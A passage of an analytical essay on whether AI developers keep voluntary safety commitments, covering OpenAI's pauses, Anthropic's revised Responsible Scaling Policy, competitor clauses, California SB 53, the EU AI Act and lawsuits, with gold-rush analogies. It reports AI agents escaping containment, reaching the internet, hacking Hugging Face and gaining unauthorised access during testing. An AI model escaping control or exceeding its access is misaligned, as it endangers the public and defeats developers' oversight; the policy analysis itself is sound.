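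A shortage of computing power may also have made it easier to be cautious, because a company that can't meet demand for its current model loses less by postponing the next one. Siddiqui reports that Altman talked to staff in September about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers, at a time when OpenAI was struggling to serve all of Astra's users.

The second pause is better evidence. On 20 September, a model in training got past OpenAI's restrictions and used another chatbot on the public internet. OpenAI stopped the run. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* records that the pause lasted until 1 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes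 frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training with tighter security and no internet access.

This time an existing promise applied, because the framework's safeguards for Critical models cover development as well as release. The company had argued that training was safe on the assumption that models couldn't reach the live internet, and one had just reached it. OpenAI stopped all the runs for up to eleven days, though it could have stopped only the affected one and claimed that the others were secure. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of a later post by Altman and Brockman, the company says the decision put it at a competitive disadvantage, but OpenAI has an interest in saying so.

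The politics of that fortnight make the motive for the pause hard to isolate. OpenAI also halted the release of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, and Brockman signed the accord the next day. With the Hugging Face hack still in the news, continuing to train after another escape would have been embarrassing at the White House. But the pause began before the signing and continued after it, which suggests it wasn't only for show.

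Anthropic had many of the same incentives but made a different choice. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing, and it too was preparing to sell shares. On 14 August, four days before OpenAI's announcement, it argued that its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Anthropic may have been right about its safeguards. But if two companies with such similar interests can disagree about whether to stop, those interests alone don't determine the decision. A lot also depends on how each company judges its own safety.

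### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had shown another kind of restraint in April 2026, when it withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale. Citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, it gave access only to selected organisations, which could use the model to secure their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

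The restriction cost Anthropic about two months of ordinary sales, less anything the selected organisations paid. The danger seems to have been real. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, although its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. This lead also suggests that Anthropic risked fairly little by waiting. If its rivals were on the trend, it could hold the model back for two months and still be ahead of them.

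It isn't clear that any earlier promise required the restriction, since Anthropic justified it by the model's ability and not by a commitment. The federal review can't explain the restriction either, because the executive order came two months later. Self-interest explains it fairly well. A wave of break-ins using Claude would have been a disaster for Anthropic, while the restricted release advertised the model's power and gave important organisations a reason to work with the company. Mythos is therefore good evidence that a developer will sometimes voluntarily delay a valuable product, but weak evidence about whether it would keep a promise it had come to regret.

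### When keeping the promise stops paying

Critics can accept all of this and still object that keeping a promise when it suits the company is weak evidence that the company will keep it when it doesn't. OpenAI paused when its containment had visibly failed, and Anthropic held back a model when it was probably ahead. Neither had to choose between keeping a promise and keeping its competitive position.

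At the start of the gold rush, people broke promises once they had more to gain by breaking them than by keeping them. People in California had reliably kept ordinary contracts for years before May 1848, which gave little warning that they would stop. Then, Umbeck writes, the gain from breaking a contract and leaving for the mines rose, and the risk of punishment fell because everyone else was leaving too. Farmers who had promised wheat to the mills let it rot in the fields, and nobody complained because the millers had gone as well. Builders abandoned half-finished houses.

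The reply is that restraint gives a company more to lose from a later breach. A company that has paused twice has employees who joined or stayed partly because it pauses, and investors who expect it to pause again. Suppose their trust is worth $20 million a month to the company, and breaking a promise would bring in $100 million at once but destroy that trust. The company then loses money by breaking the promise if it expects to need the trust for more than five months, but it will break the promise if it expects the race to end in three.

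There are some signs of such expectations. When OpenAI announced the August pause, Altman justified it partly by citing the company's earlier promise, writing that "we always said we would take action" if models' capabilities got ahead of safety. Axios reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, praised the pause as a possible guide for handling future safety concerns. People who have heard these statements will find it easier to object if the company doesn't pause next time.

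But two pauses in one summer are a short record, and people can only be disappointed by a breach they recognise. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that on the day OpenAI announced the first pause, it also said it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. It had good reason to, since most of the document dated from 2023 and OpenAI's models were reaching thresholds that had once been hypothetical. A new framework could make the next pause more or less likely, depending on whether OpenAI keeps the duty to halt.

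## The view that commitments give way when they cost a developer the race

Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in February 2026, before OpenAI rewrote its own later that year. Anthropic withdrew its 2023 promise to pause, explaining that it could not commit to such restraint alone while other developers carried on. People who doubt voluntary commitments see this as normal. They think a developer will test its models and publish its policies while doing so hardly slows it down, but will drop or rewrite any promise that would put it behind its rivals.

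### How well companies kept their 2023 promises

The most detailed check on the 2023 White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It scores the fifteen companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024, on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the wording of the eight commitments. For example, three indicators cover the promise to protect unreleased model weights: whether a company has cybersecurity practices for the weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to the staff who need it.

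A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters and settled the rest with their co-authors.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), and Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten. The companies whose promises matter most therefore scored well above the overall average.

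Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where eleven scored zero and none got full marks. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, but only the lower figure fits the other scores. Three companies scored two points out of three and the remaining two scored at most one each, so the average can't be above about 17%.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, so a company could have kept the other seven without disclosing it. Companies also have a good reason not to describe in detail how they protect model weights, because the description would help a thief. Some of the companies develop few models of their own and have little to protect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge all of this, but think it fair to judge companies that made such public promises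 by what they disclose.

Some of the scores are probably too generous. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they don't make models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

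Scores on individual indicators give this view some support. All sixteen companies described what their models can do, which also advertises them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, and only those two could show that their testing covered every risk named in the commitments. Half of the companies scored zero for rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

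However, the study doesn't measure how much keeping each promise would have hurt a company, and the companies competing hardest got the best scores. If competition were the main reason for failing to comply, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google should have been near the bottom, though they may have scored well because they have more staff to write documents. The results are better evidence that companies fail to keep promises when nobody checks than that they abandon them under pressure from rivals.

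### The finding that four leading developers weakened their pause commitments

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) bears more directly on competition. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its summer index in July. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence from before 3 June. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

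The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally" if their models approached danger thresholds. Some of the four had made their restraint conditional on what competitors did. The reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". These four companies also had the highest grades, so the developers that retreated were the ones the reviewers rated as taking safety most seriously.

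The Future of Life Institute also describes what developers said about pauses in the first half of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. But none of them promised to pause first. They wanted well-funded developers in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

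The institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. When the index came out, Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Four of the nine companies (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) didn't answer the institute's survey, so they may have missed out on marks for good practices they had never published.

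Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights. Its customers decide how to adapt and deploy a model and can add whatever safety controls they need. Mistral also told Axios that it is risky to let a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else. These objections may be fair with respect to Mistral's own grade, but they don't affect the finding on pause commitments, which concerns four other companies. Anyone can check that finding against the policies, at least where a company has published both versions.

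### Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has published every version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy originally set out AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which required stricter safeguards as models became more capable. The table shows how the promise to pause changed in four of the versions.

| Effective date | When Anthropic promised to pause | What a careless rival would change |
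|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities | Nothing, short of an extreme emergency |
| 14 May 2025 | When a model in training needed stronger security than Anthropic had in place | Anthropic might lower the safeguards it required |
| 24 February 2026 | When it was clearly ahead with a highly capable model, or all its competitors at that level were careful and it had not yet matched them | Anthropic would have no duty to pause unless it was clearly ahead |
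| 8 July 2026 | In the same two cases, though it "would strongly consider pausing" in others | The same as in February |

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not comply with its own safety procedures, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It wrote in a footnote that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose one too. It allowed an exception for a situation such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent global catastrophe, but even then it would loosen its rules only after consulting governments. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, describes the pause commitment as perhaps the most notable part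 of the policy.

By May 2025 Anthropic had reversed its position on rivals, again in a footnote. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained the words "we will pause training". But Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this seriously endangered the world. It reasoned that its models would then add little to the existing risk. If it lowered its requirements, it would publicly acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

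Anthropic's February rewrite of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went further by separating what the company planned to do whatever others did from what it recommended for the whole industry. The recommendations include the strictest safeguards, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It described the goals in its new safety roadmap as public but "not hard commitments".

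What remained of the pause commitment is in an appendix on competitors. It covers "highly capable" models, which at that point meant models that could squeeze two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic promised to delay such a model in two cases:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model like it. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
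- It has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals, one careful and one careless, are all a few weeks away from a highly capable model. Under its new promises, Anthropic would have no duty to delay, because it isn't clearly ahead and not all of its competitors are careful. Yet a pause would hurt Anthropic most in this kind of race.

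Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. The danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Governments had acted slowly, and politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Finally, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

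The race explains only part of the decision, because ambiguous tests and slow governments were also reasons for it. But the doubters' best evidence is probably in the same announcement. Anthropic wrote that it had put its ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, but that this might not be possible at higher levels. It kept the part of the policy that proved affordable and withdrew the part that looked unaffordable before having to meet it. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic was clearly supposed to stop if nobody could build the required safeguards.

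In Anthropic's defence, it changed the promise openly, using a procedure the policy had included from the start. It also acted in advance, writing that the situation it feared, in which a developer pauses while others race ahead without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". Because it had left the higher levels mostly undefined, it could have kept the promise in name by defining them loosely, but it rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy. The new version also added regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, with outside review in some circumstances.

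GovAI, an AI governance research centre, broadly accepts this defence. Its researchers write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow, though they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse. This is a reasonable judgement about Anthropic's honesty, but it concedes the doubters' main point. If Anthropic had to withdraw the commitment because it would not have followed it, the commitment was not going to hold.

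Later revisions softened the tone without restoring the promise. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, a freedom any company already has. In the July revision of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic said that it "would strongly consider pausing". Anthropic also redefined the threshold for AI that automates AI research in April and again in July. Under the July definition, AI tools could dramatically speed up research without crossing one part of the threshold, as long as something else slowed progress enough to keep the overall pace steady. Anthropic explained that the threshold had been hard to put into practice, which is probably true. But the threshold also determines which models count as highly capable, so moving it changes when Anthropic's remaining promises apply.

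### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI kept the safeguard requirements in its *Preparedness Framework* and added an exception. When OpenAI updated the framework in April 2025, it added that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It gave "shifts in the frontier landscape" as the reason. Before using this competitor clause, OpenAI would have to meet four conditions:

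- It has rigorously confirmed that the risks have actually changed.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making an adjustment.
- It has assessed that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism, as did a change that made it optional to test whether models could spread disinformation. The second change had nothing to do with what rivals did, so developers also weaken their policies for other reasons.

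OpenAI paused twice in the summer of 2026 despite the clause. Anthropic, whose new policy covered when to delay in much more detail, decided that August that it did not need to pause. The wording of a pause commitment is evidently a poor guide to what a company will do after an accident. It may be a better guide to what a company will do when a rival pulls ahead, but neither company has publicly faced that choice yet.

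OpenAI may change the clause in its rewrite of the framework. The clause will matter most for safeguards that no law requires. In a separate document about its legal duties, OpenAI describes the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation for its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

The evidence about Google DeepMind and Meta is thinner. In December 2025 both had conditions for halting development, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and Meta had plainly promised to stop. The Future of Life Institute reports that both have since weakened their pledges, but its summary doesn't quote the new wording or give either company's reasons. The institute urges Google DeepMind to "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments" and says outsiders can't tell which body in the company could halt a release without the executives'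 agreement. It makes no similar recommendation to Meta. The finding that these two companies weakened their pledges therefore rests largely on the reviewers' judgement, whereas anyone can compare Anthropic's texts.

### Why a competitor clause can help or hurt

A competitor clause can give rivals a reason to keep their promises, even though it looks like a way for a developer to get out of its own. Suppose two developers, Alpha and Beta, each have a new model and can either test it for three months or release it at once. The table shows what each would earn.

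| | Beta tests | Beta releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpha tests** | Each earns $100 million | Alpha earns $40 million, Beta $130 million |
| **Alpha releases at once** | Alpha earns $130 million, Beta $40 million | Each earns $70 million |

If Alpha promises to test whatever happens, Beta can earn an extra $30 million by releasing at once. If Alpha promises to test only as long as Beta does, and can respond quickly, then releasing at once leaves both companies with $70 million, so Beta does better by testing. If both companies have such a clause and each trusts the other to act on it, testing becomes a self-enforcing rule. This is the hopeful reading of Anthropic's appendix, and Anthropic says that commitments like these may help avoid an accidental "race to the bottom".

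The same clause can also undo restraint that would otherwise have lasted. If Alpha wrongly concludes that Beta has skipped its tests, Alpha releases its model, Beta's own clause then lets it do the same, and both end up with $70 million although neither meant to cheat. A third developer, perhaps one that never promised anything, could free both of them from their promises at once. And if Alpha needs a year to work out what Beta did, Beta keeps its $130 million, so the clause doesn't deter cheating.

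Much therefore depends on who decides that a rival has defected. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group advises on safeguards and management makes the final decision, The Decoder reports. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override that group. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy normally decide. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company. Anthropic's arrangement is stronger because more people have to agree, and some of them don't run the business. But in both companies, people with a stake in the result make the decision, and the accused rival has no chance to reply. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment helps because outsiders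 could at least dispute it, as they already dispute whether particular releases broke a framework.

It also matters how far a developer may relax its safeguards. OpenAI has to stay more protective than the rival that triggered the clause, but this requires very little if that rival has almost no safeguards. The other limit, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, is more demanding, though how much it protects depends on the kind of risk. If a rival's model already gives anyone usable instructions for a biological weapon, a second model that does the same may add little danger. Accidents are different, because each model can cause its own. If an unsecured model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year, five such models from five developers have a combined chance of nearly 10%, assuming the risks are independent. Yet each developer could truthfully say that it had added only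 about two percentage points.

OpenAI's four conditions don't require it to restore a safety requirement once the rival has improved. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors handles this better because it applies whenever all of them are careful, including after a period when one was not. But Anthropic admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether the promise applies, and a company in doubt will be tempted to conclude that it doesn't.

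In Clay and Wright's account, the gold miners were also racing each other, but they punished only the miner who broke the rules. The neighbours stopped protecting that miner's claim and kept their own claims. A developer that uses a competitor clause responds to a rival's missing safeguard by weakening its own, which exposes the public to two risky models and may hardly hurt the rival. Developers could follow the miners more closely by withholding a benefit, such as shared security information, from the defector alone and testing their own models as before.

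### Whether a lone pause helps the careless

The companies' main reply is that unconditional restraint could make the world less safe. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The argument has some force, because a paused company's customers and researchers could move to its competitors, and the public would still be exposed to whatever those competitors released.

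The argument is strongest for long pauses. OpenAI's September pause lasted at most eleven days, which is unlikely to decide who leads the industry. A pause until a company can keep out the best state hackers might last for years, and a company that paused that long would probably no longer be a frontier developer.

The argument also assumes that the company making it is more careful than those that would overtake it. Every developer can believe this about itself, but they can't all be right. Even a company that is right has to show that its presence at the frontier makes the others safer. Anthropic has some evidence for this, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. But if they were following Anthropic's example, they may also follow it when it withdraws a commitment, as GovAI fears. A company that cites its good influence as a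 reason to stay in the race should weigh that risk too.

Anthropic doesn't think developers can solve this problem by themselves. In the same policy that withdrew its promise, it wrote that the best way to carry out its recommendations was probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. These third parties would decide which companies had to show that their systems were safe, and whether they had succeeded. Voluntary auditors might do some of this work in the short run, but Anthropic also discusses national regulation, and it wants countries to harmonise their rules so that developers don't race under the weakest ones.

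## The view that commitments hold only with a state behind them

Anthropic's wish for national regulation fits a third view of voluntary commitments, that people keep rules they make themselves when they expect a government to back them. A legislature might turn the private rule into law, a judge might apply it in a dispute, or officials might threaten something harsher if it fails. People can behave well under such a threat for years, even with no police present.

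The view is hard to test because almost any well-kept rule could depend partly on a government in the background. The mining camps help test it because government arrived there in stages, on known dates.

### Judges, Congress and the miners' rules

California became a state in September 1850, but it could not give anyone title to a claim on federal land. In 1851 its legislature worked around this through section 621 of the Civil Practice Act, which required judges in mining cases to admit the miners' "customs, usages, or regulations" as evidence and to decide by them unless they conflicted with the constitution or state law. A miner whose neighbours had failed to protect him could now take a claim jumper to court, and the judge would apply the district's own rules.

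Congress did not open federal mineral land until 26 July 1866, when it let citizens, and anyone who had declared an intention to become one, file claims that followed local rules. If nobody filed a counterclaim within 90 days, the claimant could have the land surveyed and buy it for $5 an acre plus the cost of the survey. The buyer received a patent, which is a federal deed to the land.

Umbeck argues that the rules didn't depend on either law. Miners had a complete system of claims, size limits and work requirements by 1850. He also found three signs that federal recognition changed little:

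- California's gold output stayed between $17.1 million and $18.3 million in every year from 1865 to 1871.
- Miners had patented only four claims by 1867, and they patented six in 1869 and 1870 together.
- J. Ross Browne, a government agent, described hundreds of mines in a report of 1868, and Umbeck could find no systematic change after 1866 in how miners used their resources.

The early dates are Umbeck's best evidence. Miners who agreed on claims in 1849 can't have been following a law of 1851, so the state did not create the rules. But the dates are weaker evidence about why the rules lasted. Most of the codes that Clay and Wright collected date from after the rush, when judges were already applying miners' customs, so those codes are evidence about rules that courts backed.

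The output figures are from the wrong year to test whether state enforcement mattered, because by 1866 judges had been applying the miners' rules for fifteen years. Even if the courts had been decisive in 1851, output would probably have stayed flat in 1866, when Congress largely confirmed existing practice. Comparing 1850 with 1852 would be more relevant, but California's population more than doubled between the end of 1849 and the end of 1852, which would hide the effect of almost any law.

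The patent figures have a different weakness. Many miners could not have applied before 1870, because the 1866 Act offered patents only for veins in rock and Congress did not extend them to gold in loose gravel until that year. Umbeck concludes that miners who could have applied but did not apparently thought a federal deed wasn't worth the cost. That may have been because state courts already protected them.

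Clay and Wright, in their chapter of the Cole and Ostrom volume, doubt that miners had much security to begin with. The work rules forced courts to decide what counted as work and which excuses for idleness were acceptable, and the result was "an endless stream of disputes and litigation". The number of lawsuits suggests that neighbours and miners' juries often failed to settle disputes, and that miners thought the courts were worth using. It doesn't show that the rules would have collapsed without courts, because people can sue only where there are judges, and few records survive of disputes settled without going to court.

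The best evidence that miners expected recognition comes from how Congress had treated farmers. American settlers had long squatted on public land before it was for sale, and Congress had repeatedly let them buy it. The Preemption Act of 1841 made this practice general. Until they could buy, farmers protected their plots through claim clubs, whose rules closely resembled a mining district's code. Clay and Wright note that people often made this comparison during the gold rush. A miner who knew this history had good reason to think that Congress would eventually favour whoever held the ground under local rules.

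But most miners soon moved on from a claim, so a title that might arrive in ten years was worth little to them. The expectation of a title probably mattered more to people digging tunnels and ditches. They also had reason to fear Congress, which was considering licences, auctions and leases for the goldfields.

Official rules could fail too. From 1824, the federal government gave miners around Galena, Illinois, exclusive permits to dig for lead if they took their ore to licensed smelters, which owed the government 10 per cent. The system worked reasonably well for a few years. In the 1830s many people stopped paying, and federal agents helped the smelters avoid payment and fraudulently sold mineral land at farmland prices. The government earned nothing from the mining boom of 1836 to 1840. The rule at Galena was backed by law, but it held less well than the rules that neighbours upheld in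 many California camps, because nobody with authority at Galena was willing and able to enforce it.

### The laws that bind developers in December 2026

Like the Act of 1851, California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, gives legal force to rules that private parties write. The legislators observed that the major AI developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. *California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, requires companies to publish a framework and follow it if they have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

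Each developer writes its own rules, whereas a miner had to follow the majority's code. The table shows how far the California law turns the developers' main promises into legal duties.

| Voluntary promise | Position under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Duty, with a review at least once a year |
| Follow the framework | Duty |
| Keep the same danger thresholds | No duty, but the developer must publish any important change and its reasons within 30 days |
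| Let outsiders assess models | No duty, but the developer must describe its approach and report how far outsiders were involved |
| Have a board committee review compliance | No duty, but the developer must describe its internal governance |
| Report incidents | Duty for "critical safety incidents", within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life or of serious injury |
| Pause | No duty, unless the developer's own framework contains one |

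The duty to report incidents is narrow. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face without any reported injuries, so unless the exception applied, OpenAI may have had no duty under this law to report one of the most serious AI incidents of the year.

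New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It adds similar duties, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois legislators had also passed a frontier safety bill by June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

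The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Companies with the most capable models must test them, secure them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission has been able to fine these companies since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

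These penalties differ in what they could deter. In the earlier example of Alpha and Beta, a developer gained $30 million by releasing a model without testing it. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so the developer would still profit unless a court found at least thirty violations. If the developer had a turnover of $20 billion, the European maximum would be $600 million. A 5% chance of paying that would cancel the gain, though the Commission could choose a much smaller fine.

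California's penalty also depends on one official, because only the attorney general can sue for it. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the new law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The watchdog could do little more than complain publicly, as it could have done about a voluntary promise.

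State laws may not last, either. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although an order cannot repeal them. Congress could override them, and SB 53 explicitly gives way to federal law where the two conflict. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that a bipartisan draft could displace three state laws on frontier developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a related bill in July, which Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes as a risk-based national framework.

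Senate negotiators had a stronger version by September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that they wanted AI companies to owe a legal duty of care and the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws. Congress does not appear to have passed any of these proposals by early December. If Congress overrode SB 53 without an equivalent duty, developers' promises to follow their frameworks would become voluntary again.

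### The freedom not to pause

Legislators have mostly written into law what developers were already doing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the original RAISE Act, but the version the state adopted does not contain it.

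This pattern supports the doubters in one respect, because the costliest promise, to pause, is one that SB 53 leaves to the developer.

A developer that wrote a clear pause commitment into its compliance framework would have to honor it, because failing to follow the framework breaks the law. But this gives the developer a reason to write something vaguer. It can also put its voluntary promises in a different document. Anthropic, for example, publishes a compliance framework for the California law and treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. Anthropic remains free to rewrite that policy, even though the state can hold it to the compliance framework.

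Europe comes closer to a duty to pause. The Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing. Companies may also sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to continue developing or selling a model only if they judge its serious risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Each signatory still proposes its own test of what is acceptable, but it has to justify that test to a regulator that can fine it.

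Law can also discourage a pause. In September 2026, plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, arguing that paying subscribers could suffer (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so a company that pauses alone faces no such claim. But leading developers have said they would rather pause together, and they may need a government to permit a joint pause as much as to enforce it.

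LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that online safety and consumer groups sought the opposite less than two months later, suing five leading AI companies on 12 November to halt further development. Until courts rule on such cases, a developer can't be sure whether slowing down or carrying on is the greater legal risk.

### When a public promise becomes a deceptive statement

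A company can break the law by misleading people about its safety practices even if no law required those practices. California's unfair competition law covers business conduct that is likely to deceive the public, and the state doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. SB 53 also specifically bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

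Suppose a developer writes that its staff watch every test of a dangerous model, when nobody watches at night. The statement is false when it is published, and customers may rely on it. Now suppose the developer writes that it will pause if a model becomes too dangerous, means it, and openly withdraws the promise two years later. Deception is much harder to prove in this case, because the developer described its intentions truthfully and announced when they changed. It would be easier to prove if the developer had never meant to pause, or if it kept advertising the promise after abandoning it.

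California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is now testing the first kind of case. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that he sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. In a press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026), Bonta says the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

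The suit, California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, compares what OpenAI told the public with what it allegedly did. OpenAI had said it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, the company missed or ignored signs that its AI agents had escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

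Bonta also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the second allegation is true, a state investigation has uncovered something that voluntary reporting had not. It did so even though, Bonta says, OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

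The cover page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The older laws may be more powerful. The unfair competition law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation, so if a court treated a misleading statement to each of a million users as a separate violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. A court could count far fewer violations or set a much smaller penalty. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on a promise, because it concerns the public danger that OpenAI's testing allegedly created.

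Other states have brought similar cases over OpenAI's consumer products. The Florida Attorney General sued in June under the state's deceptive practices law and wants the court to hold Altman personally liable. Eight more attorneys general sued in October, alleging that OpenAI had falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

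Deception law makes it risky for a developer to claim a safeguard it doesn't have. It does much less to make a developer keep a burdensome safeguard, because the developer can avoid liability by promising less. A company that wrote only that it "may utilize" certain procedures, as xAI did, would be hard to catch in a lie. The law therefore probably makes safety frameworks both more honest and less ambitious.

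OpenAI had also made safety promises directly to California before the suit. Its commercial business grew out of a charity, and the state's attorney general supervises charitable assets, so the company had to satisfy Attorney General Bonta before restructuring in 2025. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said his office had secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized". About a year later, he accused the company of putting growth and speed ahead of safety. If he is right, even a promise that a state had negotiated did not hold.

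### When Washington acts against one developer

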